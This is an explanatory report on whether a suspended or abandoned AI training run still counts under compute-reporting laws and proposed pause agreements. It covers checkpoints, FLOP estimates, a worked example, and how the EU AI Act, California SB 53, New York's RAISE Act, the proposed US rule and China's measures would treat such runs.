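# Whether Paused AI Training Still Counts as Active Under Compute-Reporting Rules and Pause Agreements

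## What does it mean to pause AI training?

Training is the computing process that turns a large body of data into an AI model. Models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consist mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training run adjusts in small steps until the model performs well. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Since 2023, governments have attached legal duties to such runs, usually once the computation exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would halt the largest runs, and AI companies announced their own pauses in 2026.

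To pause a training run is to stop it while keeping what is needed to continue, including the partly trained model, the chips and the engineers. Whether a paused run counts as "active" has different consequences under reporting rules and pause agreements. A reporting rule requires the developer to tell an authority about the run or the model but allows training to continue, while a pause agreement forbids the training itself. An overly broad definition of "active" would add some paperwork under a reporting law, but in a pause agreement it could put a developer in breach even after it has switched everything off. Reporting duties are already law in some places, but no binding agreement to pause AI training was publicly known by late 2026, only proposals, drafts and voluntary statements.

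### Training runs and checkpoints

A training run repeats the same cycle at every step. The chips pass a batch of data through the model to get its predictions (the forward pass) and trace the errors back to individual parameters (the backward pass). Then the optimizer, a part of the training software, calculates a small change to each parameter and applies it.

Developers usually begin with pre-training, the largest stage. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one such stage in unusual detail. Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.6 trillion tokens of text. It used a cluster, a connected set of chips working on one job, of up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s. Meta then tuned the model to follow instructions and improved particular skills such as coding. The paper calls this stage "post-training", a term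 it uses for any training outside pre-training, which covers both fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own attempts.

A company can halt all pre-training and still make its models more capable through post-training. Post-training used to take much less compute than pre-training, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, still describes it that way, but the description is now dated. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, believes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 partly because the company chose to scale up post-training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same shift across the industry, towards applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing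 pre-trained models.

Large training runs often stop for routine reasons. Over 54 days of pre-training, Meta counted 466 interruptions, more than eight a day. Hardware faults caused most of them, but 47 were planned, for firmware upgrades or changes to the configuration or dataset. Automation handled all but three of the interruptions without significant help from staff.

Interruptions are tolerable because training can continue from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Besides the weights, a checkpoint holds the running statistics that common optimizers keep on every parameter. These statistics make up most of the file and are needed for a successful restart, according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on checkpointing software. A full restore also brings back the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generators and the run's position in the data. *SOLAR*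 (2026) tested how exact such a restore can be by deliberately disrupting a run, rolling it back to a checkpoint and comparing it with an undisturbed run. The two matched to within 3 parts in 10 million and drew identical data samples. The models tested had at most a billion parameters, so the figure may not carry over to the largest runs, but Meta's hundreds of restarts suggest that restoring from checkpoints does.

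Developers can also move a checkpoint to different hardware or storage. *Goku* (2025), a paper on a family of video-generating models, reports using software that re-divides a checkpoint so that training can resume on a different number of chips or from different storage. *Compass* (2024), a paper on a language model for South-east Asia, reports sending checkpoints to a remote repository and deleting the local files to save disk space. Training could still resume from any of those checkpoints.

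When a board or a regulator orders a pause, engineers stop training the same way they would for a firmware upgrade. The two stops differ in how long they last and in what the developer intends.

### Training compute and computing capacity

People use the word "compute" for two quantities that a pause affects differently. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Computing capacity is the number of operations a set of chips can perform each second, measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Capacity is then something like the car's top speed.

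One formula connects them:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

A chip's peak speed is the figure its manufacturer gives. For the H100, NVIDIA gives 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit (half-precision) number format. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 trillion for the same format because it assumes sparsity, a technique that skips part of the arithmetic. If a rule sets a limit in FLOP per second without saying whether to assume sparsity, the same chip's counted capacity can differ by a factor of two. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, about 990 trillion half-precision operations per second without sparsity. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), however, compares chips by their 8-bit operations where the chips support them.

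No real training run reaches its chips' theoretical peak throughput, because the chips spend time waiting for memory, the network and software. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) defines the share achieved as actual throughput divided by theoretical peak. Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3, and *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its model database, puts large distributed runs at around 30 to 50%. The guide also gives an older example, in which OpenAI trained an image model for about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. At an assumed 30% of peak, that comes to 8.1×10^21 FLOP. The share is probably lower for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% for pre-training. Even for pre-training, Epoch AI's assumptions vary between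 its works, so an outsider's estimate from hardware alone can easily be off by a factor of two.

A developer can also calculate the total without hardware records. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For Llama 3, that is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports. Rules can impose duties before a run begins because the developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance and so knows roughly how much compute the run will use.

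The formula can also be rearranged to give training time. *DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on training methods, divides the total FLOP required by the product of the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that peak achieved. Replacing the total with the FLOP remaining before a threshold gives the restart time, which is how long a developer would need to take a suspended run past that threshold after resuming it.

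### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has 120,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 990 trillion FLOP per second, and runs them at 40% of that peak. Together they perform about 4.75×10^19 FLOP per second, or about 4.1×10^24 FLOP a day. The developer plans a training run of just over 10^26 FLOP, a threshold lawmakers have used, and expects it to take about 24 days.

The training run stops on day 15, after using about 6.2×10^25 FLOP, and the developer keeps the checkpoint. Reaching 10^26 FLOP from there would take about 3.8×10^25 more, or about 9 days of training at the same rate.

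The cluster is a plausible size. Epoch AI counted about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the largest single site in September 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026, so the invented developer would have led the world in 2024 and been well behind in 2026. The checkpoint has already received about 1.6 times the compute that Meta spent pre-training its largest Llama 3 model, which Meta finished and released. The developer could take it straight to post-training and have a product. Half-trained models also have smaller uses. For example, Meta took a half-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and briefly trained copies of it on new datasets to assess the data's value.

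The 9-day estimate is rough. It leaves out breakdowns, but these would add at most about a day if more than 90% of elapsed time went to useful training, as at Meta. The share of peak performance matters more. At 20% of peak instead of 40%, the restart time doubles to nearly 19 days. The developer could also move the checkpoint to a different cluster. On a site with 760,000 H100-equivalents, still at 40% of peak, the remaining work would take about a day and a half. That is optimistic, since the share tends to fall as clusters grow (Meta's fell from 43% to 41% when it doubled its chips), but any restart time depends on the chips the developer can get when it resumes.

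### The states of a run

A training run can be planned, running, suspended or abandoned, and an abandoned run may or may not leave a checkpoint. The table shows what remains in each case, with times from the invented example.

| State | Weights | Code, data and staff | Chips | How easily the developer reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned run: decided on, not begun | None yet | Ready or nearly so | Idle, or busy with other work | Starts at will; about 24 days to 10^26 FLOP |
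| Running | Change at every step | In use | In use | Stops at will; loses only the work since the last checkpoint |
| Suspended run: stopped, checkpoint kept | Saved at 6.2×10^25 FLOP | In place | Idle, or busy with other work | Resumes at will; about 9 days to 10^26 FLOP |
| Abandoned run, checkpoint kept | Saved at 6.2×10^25 FLOP | Usually in place at first; staff move on | Free for other projects | Changes its mind; about 9 days, plus time to reassemble people and chips |
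| Abandoned run, checkpoint deleted | Gone, if no copy survives | Usually in place at first; staff move on | Free for other projects | Starts again from nothing; about 24 days |

When a developer abandons a training run but keeps its checkpoint, the run at first differs from a suspended one only in that the developer has announced it will not resume training. The run may become harder to resume over the following months as engineers join other projects and the software changes, but a company that wanted to keep that option open could do so cheaply.

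Deletion is a physical change, and in the example the developer loses 15 days of computing. How final the deletion is depends on whether copies exist elsewhere. If a developer keeps copies in separate storage, as the *Compass* developers did, wiping the disks beside the cluster would leave a copy of every checkpoint. The team would also still have the cleaned data, the settings that worked and what it learned, so a second attempt may go more smoothly than the first. Other models may also retain improvements made using the deleted model. Meta used its largest Llama 3 model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, and deleting the large model afterwards would not have undone those improvements.

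The chips are the part most likely to change use during a pause. Some clusters will sit idle, installed and usable but with no workload. More often, the owner will probably use them for other work, such as serving finished models to users, which makes them repurposable hardware that could be switched back to training. Developers have plenty of other work for them, since final training runs make up the smaller part of spending on computing for research and development in the accounts Epoch AI examined. Some developers also don't own most of their chips. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent theirs from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, so a long pause might lead those companies to rent the machines to someone else.

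### What a rule can attach to

A law or an agreement has to be based on something people can observe or ask about. This can be conduct (is training happening?), the model (how much compute has it received?) or capacity (what could the chips do?). These questions have different answers on day 16 of the example.

Under a rule about conduct, the developer has stopped. But the rule needs to define stopping, because a run like Meta's halts several times on an ordinary day. It also needs to specify which work counts as training. On day 16, the hypothetical developer might apply reinforcement learning to an older model on the same 120,000 chips, and an observer outside the building would see little difference.

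A rule about the model applies to the total compute used to train it, which is 6.2×10^25 FLOP so far and cannot fall during a pause. If the threshold is 5×10^25 FLOP, the model crossed it on day 13 and stays above it however long the pause lasts. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the model remains 9 days of training short of it until the run resumes. Much therefore depends on which compute is counted. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that there is no agreed standard, and that most estimates count only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and fine-tuning.

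Pausing training does not change a cluster's capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measures capacity by adding up the advertised maximum performance of every chip in a system, which gives 2.0×10^20 FLOP per second for the 200,000 chips of xAI's Colossus. By that method, the hypothetical cluster rates about 1.2×10^20 on both day 14, when it is training, and day 16, when it is not. Even busy sites run below capacity, and Epoch AI puts the average power draw of large AI data centres at 60 to 80% of their maximum because of idle time and maintenance. A duty based on capacity would continue through any pause, though it might fall on the cloud company if the developer rents its chips.

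A developer can also change one of these without changing the others. If it deletes the checkpoint but keeps the cluster, it can still train another model. It could instead give up the lease on its chips and keep the checkpoint. It would then have no computing capacity of its own, but could reach the threshold with 9 days of training on any cluster of the same size.

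## Do reporting laws still apply to a run that has stopped?

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 contain no provision on suspended training. Whether a duty still applies after a pause depends on the verb the rule uses to describe what triggers it, and often on the verb's tense. A developer that pauses a training run has still "initiated" it, but may no longer "plan" or "intend" to continue.

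The example developer stopped on day 15 at 6.2×10^25 FLOP, short of the 10^26 it had planned to pass. In the EU, its notice would have been due before it stopped, assuming it meant to release the model there. In California, it would probably remain a regulated developer as long as it meant to resume. Under the US proposal, which never took effect, it would soon have had no run to report unless it planned to resume within six months.

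### European Union

The AI Act places its strictest duties for AI models on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". General-purpose models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, as large language models do. A model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which the example run did on day 3.

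Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission "without delay" and no later than two weeks after the condition "is met or it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52* page, text consolidated to 27 July 2026). The two weeks can therefore start before the run crosses the threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) go a little further than the wording of the article. They call for a notice when the provider can reasonably foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely", even if it does not yet know that this will happen. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total training compute before they start and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate passes 10^25 FLOP.

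If the example developer made its estimate the day before training began, its notice was due by day 14, the day before it stopped. If it settled the plan a month earlier, which is more likely for a run on 120,000 chips, the notice was due about two weeks before training began. A developer that wrongly waited until the run actually crossed the threshold on day 3 would have calculated a deadline of day 17. The pause on day 15 would not have excused it from giving notice, because the model had already met the condition.

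The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. The example developer would have reported 1.0×10^26 FLOP, and training then stopped at about 60% of that. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines expressly require it to correct the figure or report that training has stopped. Under the guidelines, providers whose estimate falls below the threshold should keep monitoring their compute, but this is meant to catch an unexpected crossing. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these duties, expects "proactive reporting" from providers of systemic-risk models, so a careful company would probably mention a long suspension anyway.

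If the developer had instead stopped at the end of day 2, at about 8×10^24 FLOP, but meant to resume, it would probably still have had to give notice because it would still have expected to cross the 10^25 threshold. But the guidelines apply the systemic-risk duties themselves, such as evaluating the model and protecting it against theft, only once the model meets the condition.

At 6.2×10^25, the example model is well past that point. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins when the large pre-training run starts, and the same lifecycle covers development, release and use. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout, with no exception for periods without training. By inference, the provider must still protect a stored checkpoint, and resuming the run continues the same model rather than creating a new one.

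All of this assumes the model is intended for the EU market. Article 3 defines a provider as someone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. On a literal reading, a checkpoint that has never left the company has no provider and isn't a general-purpose AI model, so nobody would owe a notice for it. But the early-notice rule would then rarely apply, since developers normally finish training a model before they put it on the market.

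The European Commission seems to look at what the developer intends. When the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, its guidelines called for notices from developers that had trained such a model, were training one or planned to, "with a view to placing the model on the market". That list would cover a suspended run, though it doesn't name one. The Commission's *General FAQ* likewise describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market".

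Under this approach, a developer that suspends a run but still intends to release the model in the EU remains subject to the rules, while one that never intended to release it there probably isn't. A developer that abandons the run no longer intends to release the model, so presumably it takes on no new duties. It would still be responsible for any deadline it had already missed, and the guidelines provide no procedure for withdrawing a notice.

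Under the guidelines, a model that stays inside the company still counts as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or for processes that affect people's rights in the EU. A developer might pause a run and then use the checkpoint to generate training data for a product it sells in Europe. The guidelines do not discuss this case, and it is arguable whether such use is "essential" to the product.

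A provider can try to take its model out of the systemic-risk class, but the procedures are poorly suited to a pause. The provider can argue in its notification that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, a standard that rises as the most advanced models improve. The Commission makes that comparison at the time of notification, which in the example came before the pause, so it doesn't consider how far a checkpoint frozen for a year should have fallen behind newer models. The Commission also rejects arguments based on safety measures, and it might well treat a promise to keep the checkpoint locked away as a safety measure.

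If the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the systemic-risk duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, as they very likely would if it resumed training. Providers of models that the Commission itself designated as presenting systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months, with new reasons. The rules give no express way to end the duties for a developer that notified in the ordinary way, offered no arguments and then paused.

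Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has reported, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk. The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act but do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer could therefore contest the Commission's view of models that have not reached the market.

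### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. DLA Piper (2025) traces its threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, to a Biden-era executive order. The act's text, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines the developer and the model in different tenses.

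A model is a "frontier model" only if it "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A "frontier developer" is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass that threshold. A developer can therefore be a frontier developer even if its model is not yet a frontier model.

The example developer became a frontier developer on day 1, when it initiated training with the intention of passing 10^26 operations. It remained one after suspending the run on day 15, provided that it still meant to finish. A developer that only plans a run is not covered yet, because it has not initiated training.

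If the developer drops its intention, it has still initiated training, but it has used only 6.2×10^25 operations and no longer intends to use more. On the most natural reading, this run then no longer makes it a frontier developer. SB 53 does not specify when to test the intention or what would show that a developer has given it up, and it does not require an announcement. A company able to plan a run this large may well have trained another model past 10^26 operations, in which case it stays covered whatever happens to this one. It would probably stay covered even if it deleted that other model, because it would still have "trained" it.

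The word "initiated" in the enacted law keeps a developer covered even if its only large run is suspended. Summaries of the law can hide this. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* describes frontier developers as entities that have trained or "are training" a frontier model. Under that wording, the developer would drop out of the law on the day the run stopped.

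Being a frontier developer does not by itself create much to report, because SB 53 has no duty to notify anyone when training starts or stops. Its main duties attach to later events or to frontier models that already exist:

- Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report on it.
- It must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
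- A large frontier developer, one whose revenue together with its affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must send the same office summaries of its risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months.

The checkpoint in the example probably falls outside these duties, since nobody has trained it with more than 10^26 operations. If someone stole it and used it to injure people, the developer would be "encouraged, but not required" to report the theft, as SB 53 provides for incidents involving smaller foundation models.

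The narrower reading is more likely because the definition of a frontier model is in the past tense and does not mention intention. The opposite reading is still arguable, since a person can "initiate" the training of a frontier model only if the term includes models still in training. On that reading, the checkpoint might count as a frontier model from day 1.

The position changes if the developer pauses after crossing 10^26 operations, for example between pre-training and fine-tuning. The stored model is then a frontier model, even though nobody outside the company has used it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers risk from "storage", and the law requires a large developer's framework to address the security of unreleased weights. A pause would not suspend either provision.

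SB 53 may also give legal weight to what companies announce about a pause. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A company that claimed to have stopped training a frontier model for safety reasons while training continued could plausibly breach that rule. Large developers must also comply with their own published frameworks. If a developer's framework committed it to keeping a run stopped until certain safeguards were ready, resuming early could be a violation. The developer could, however, change the framework if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change.

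California may revise the definitions. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update them. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. These aims conflict for a suspended run. A test based on intention tells the developer early whether it is covered, but an outsider can't easily check whether a company still intends to finish the run.

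Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's listing, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

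The original RAISE Act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California on which models it covers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that New York has adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

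New York therefore probably treats a suspended run as California does, though this is inferred from the similarity of the two laws. One law-firm summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model, which would leave out a developer whose only large run is unfinished. That wording may just be shorthand, like Crowell & Moring's paraphrase of the California law. Whether Illinois's SB 315 covers the example developer also depends on how it words the definition. A definition based on initiated training and intended compute would include the developer, while one limited to models already trained past 10^26 would not.

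### The proposed federal rule

The United States nearly adopted a regular federal reporting schedule for training runs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", powerful "dual-use foundation models". The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent these companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed in September 2024 to make the reporting regular.

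The proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2024), applied to any US person or company that "engages in, or plans, within six months, to engage in" what it called applicable activities. One was "conducting any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations", and another concerned large computing clusters. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

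The reporting would have worked as follows:

1. On 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, a company with applicable activities would email a notice to BIS. The notice would cover the past quarter and anything planned for the next six months.
2. BIS would reply with questions about the company's training, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them and what safety tests had found. The company would have 30 days to answer.
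3. If a notice or answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit it. It would have 7 days to answer any follow-up questions.
4. Once it had no applicable activities left, the company would email a statement to that effect every quarter. After seven such statements in a row, it could stop until it had something new to report.

BIS's commentary counted the six months from the end of the quarter, while its draft text counted them from the notice, so under the draft a notice due on 15 April covered plans up to 15 October. The look-back over the past quarter was clearest in the commentary, and Arnold & Porter's *Commerce, BIS Proposes Rule To Require Reporting From Companies* (2024) interprets the proposal as including it.

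If the rule had been in force, developers would have had to report planned runs before training began. Suppose the example developer had trained from 1 May to 15 May. If the plan already existed on 15 April, the notice due that day would have had to include the run, because it fell within the next six months.

How the proposal applies to the notice due on 15 July is less clear. The notice covers April to June, when the developer conducted a training run but used only 6.2×10^25 operations. Read literally, "using more than 10^26" excludes this run. But a regulator could argue that the phrase refers to the run's planned size, since BIS wanted to hear about training while it was under way. The proposal defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, but did not say whether to judge an unfinished run by its planned or actual size.

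By 15 October the answer no longer depends on that dispute. No training took place between July and September, and with no date for resuming, the developer has no plan to pass 10^26 in the next six months. The suspended run would therefore not be reportable, although its checkpoint would still be 9 days of training from the threshold. This is an inference from the draft text. The proposal did not define "plan", and BIS might have taken a stricter view of what counts as one.

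If April's notice was its last with anything to report, the developer would still have owed statements of no applicable activities for the next seven quarters, the last due in January, 21 months after the notice. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024) treats the seven statements as the way to end the duty. It adds that the penalties for a company's failure to report could have included a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

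BIS would have kept hearing from the company, but these statements would not have shown that it was keeping a checkpoint. A developer that restarted quickly could also have passed 10^26 operations weeks before its next notice was due. Suppose it told BIS on 15 October that it had no applicable activities, decided the next day to resume and passed 10^26 nine days later. Its next notice would not have been due until 15 January, nearly 12 weeks after the crossing. The proposal also did not make clear whether the resumed training belonged to the original run. If BIS treated the final 3.8×10^25 operations as a separate run, they would not have been reportable.

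The executive order was broader than the proposed rule on this point. It required information about "ongoing or planned activities" and had no six-month limit. A developer that kept a checkpoint and had said it intended to finish the run would have met that description fairly easily, even if it had set no date for doing so.

The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as proposed but not finalised, and President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025. As of March 2026 Congress had passed nothing to replace it, and Cooley described the US approach as "state-led". The California law does not bring back a quarterly notice of training runs, and neither does the New York law, as far as its published summaries show.

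### China

China's binding duties fall mainly on companies that offer a service to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover companies that provide such services to the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The measures set no compute threshold, so by inference the example run would trigger none of these duties, whether planned, running, suspended or abandoned, until the developer launched a public service based on the model. A company that already runs a public chatbot keeps its duties for that chatbot while it pauses training on the successor.

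### How the rules compare

Entries marked "inferred" apply the wording of a rule to a situation it does not mention.

| Instrument | What triggers a duty | Planned run | Suspended run | Abandoned run | How the duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (fines since August 2026) | Model passes 10^25 FLOP, or the provider knows it will | Notice due within two weeks of knowing, if the model is meant for the EU market | Notice still owed; risk duties continue if the run has passed 10^25 (inferred) | No new duties if the developer will neither release nor use the model; missed deadlines still count (inferred) | Commission accepts the provider's arguments or reverses a designation; no procedure for a pause |
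| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developer initiates training and intends to pass 10^26; most duties need a model already past it | Not covered until training begins | Developer covered while it intends to pass 10^26; a smaller checkpoint probably is not (inferred) | Below 10^26, the run no longer makes the developer covered; above it, the developer stays covered (inferred) | No stated end |
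| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Probably as in California (inferred) | Probably as in California (inferred) | Probably as in California (inferred) | Probably as in California (inferred) |
| US proposed rule (2024, never in force) | Developer conducts a run using more than 10^26, or plans one within six months | Reportable if due within six months | Below 10^26 with no restart date, not reportable after at most one more notice (inferred) | Same as a suspended run with no restart date (inferred) | Seven quarterly statements of no applicable activities |
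| China's interim measures (in force since August 2023) | Company offers a generative AI service to the public | No duty (inferred) | No duty unless the model is already in a public service (inferred) | No duty unless the model is already in a public service (inferred) | Company stops offering the service (inferred) |

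## Does computation spent before a pause still count afterwards?

Computation spent before a pause still counts under the EU and California rules. Both use cumulative counting, which adds up all the compute that has gone into a model, however often training stopped. When the example developer resumes its suspended run, the count continues from 6.2×10^25 FLOP.

A rule could instead count each run separately. A developer could then train a model with 6×10^25 FLOP, pause, restore the checkpoint and add another 6×10^25 without any run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. The proposed US rule could be read that way.

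Cumulative counting is simple when a developer resumes training the same weights, but harder when only part of the earlier work survives, such as text the old model wrote or lessons its engineers learned.

### What goes into the total

The European Commission generally expects providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including pre-training, post-training and generating synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges several models, or starts a new one from existing weights, it must add the compute used to train those weights.

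Under the guidelines, providers need not count computing that does not improve the model, such as safety testing, or computing that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research or failed experiments. They also need not count the training of a "parent" model used in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs.

California's SB 53 has a shorter definition, which in the text published by Counsel Stack counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* both describe the threshold as covering initial training and later changes together. The definition does not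 mention pauses, synthetic data or discarded weights. Computation from before and after a pause should still count together, whether a court treats resumed training as part of the original run or as a later modification.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found it unclear whether the Biden-era executive order counted fine-tuning compute. They recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found a statistically significant performance improvement (about 2%) at around 14.4%. Exempting fine-tuning below 15% would let a developer exceed a threshold while its counted total stayed under it. For example, under a 10^26 FLOP threshold, a developer that paused at 9×10^25 FLOP could add 1.3×10^25 of fine-tuning, for a true total of 1.03×10^26, and still count only 9×10^25.

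The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* sets out an AI industry body's advice on counting. It recommends leaving out two kinds of computing that matter for a suspended run:

- **Recomputed operations.** To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again when needed. The extra operations do not make the model more capable. Engineers call this technique gradient checkpointing, but it has nothing to do with the saved checkpoints from which a run resumes.
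- **Discarded versions and branches.** Developers try out versions of a model that they later drop. The Forum would exclude these because the final model does not explicitly include information from them.

The Commission also excludes recomputed operations. It has no explicit rule on discarded branches, although its exclusion for lessons learned by humans would cover many of them.

The Forum's exclusion could also apply to part of a single run. Suppose something goes wrong on day 15 and the example developer resumes from the checkpoint it saved on day 14. The final model contains none of day 15's training, about 4×10^24 FLOP, so the developer could reasonably leave it out of its count. An inspector adding up hardware records would still find that computation, because the chips performed it.

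### Three ways to continue

The example developer has a checkpoint at 6.2×10^25 FLOP and is ready to train again. In each case below, it trains for another 4×10^25 FLOP, which takes about 10 days on its cluster.

**If the developer resumes the same checkpoint**, the model's total becomes 1.02×10^26 FLOP, just over California's threshold. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the EU guidelines mean that later training by the original provider never creates a new model. On that reading, the developer cannot restart the count by calling the resumed run a new version.

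*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a narrower convention that counts only the final pre-training run. Under that convention, the total would stay at 6.2×10^25 if the extra 4×10^25 was used for reinforcement learning.

If the developer starts afresh and discards the old weights, the new model's total is 4×10^25 operations under all the main counting rules, even though the developer has now used 1.02×10^26 on the two attempts. The rules count only the computation that went into a model, so what its engineers learned from the old run doesn't add to the total.

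This works only if the developer discards the weights completely. If it used them to initialise the new model, the Commission would also count the earlier 6.2×10^25.

**The developer trains a new model on text from the suspended one.** Suppose the suspended model has 500 billion parameters and writes 10 trillion tokens, including those the developer later discards. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this uses 10^25 FLOP. Under the EU guidelines, the new model's total includes this compute if the text stays private, which makes it 5×10^25 FLOP. If the public can access the text, the total is 4×10^25. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data.

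Assuming that training on text the suspended model generated is a form of distillation, the 6.2×10^25 FLOP used to train that model counts in neither total. A developer can therefore transfer some of a suspended model's abilities to another model without counting the compute used to train the suspended one.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, would leave out even the compute used to generate the text. Erben and colleagues argue that other developers could reuse such data and that auditors would struggle to trace it, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation as something to count. They would include the older model's compute if that model supplied "soft labels", the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, during the new model's training.

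Pistillo and Villalobos, by contrast, recommend that regulators account for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer builds one model from another. If regulators applied the full tenfold factor, they would treat the new model as if it had used 4×10^26 FLOP.

| Counting rule | Resumes the checkpoint | Starts afresh | New model trained on the old one's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | 1.02×10^26 | 4×10^25 | 5×10^25 if the text is private, 4×10^25 if public |
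| California SB 53 | 1.02×10^26 | 4×10^25 (inferred) | 4×10^25 (inferred) |
| Frontier Model Forum advice | 1.02×10^26 (inferred) | 4×10^25 | 4×10^25 (inferred) |
| Erben and colleagues' proposal | 1.02×10^26 | 4×10^25 | 4×10^25, plus the older model's computing if it supplies soft labels |
| Pistillo and Villalobos' proposal for reused models | Not aimed at this case | Not aimed at this case | Up to 4×10^26 |
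| Each run counted separately (hypothetical) | 4×10^25 | 4×10^25 | 4×10^25 |

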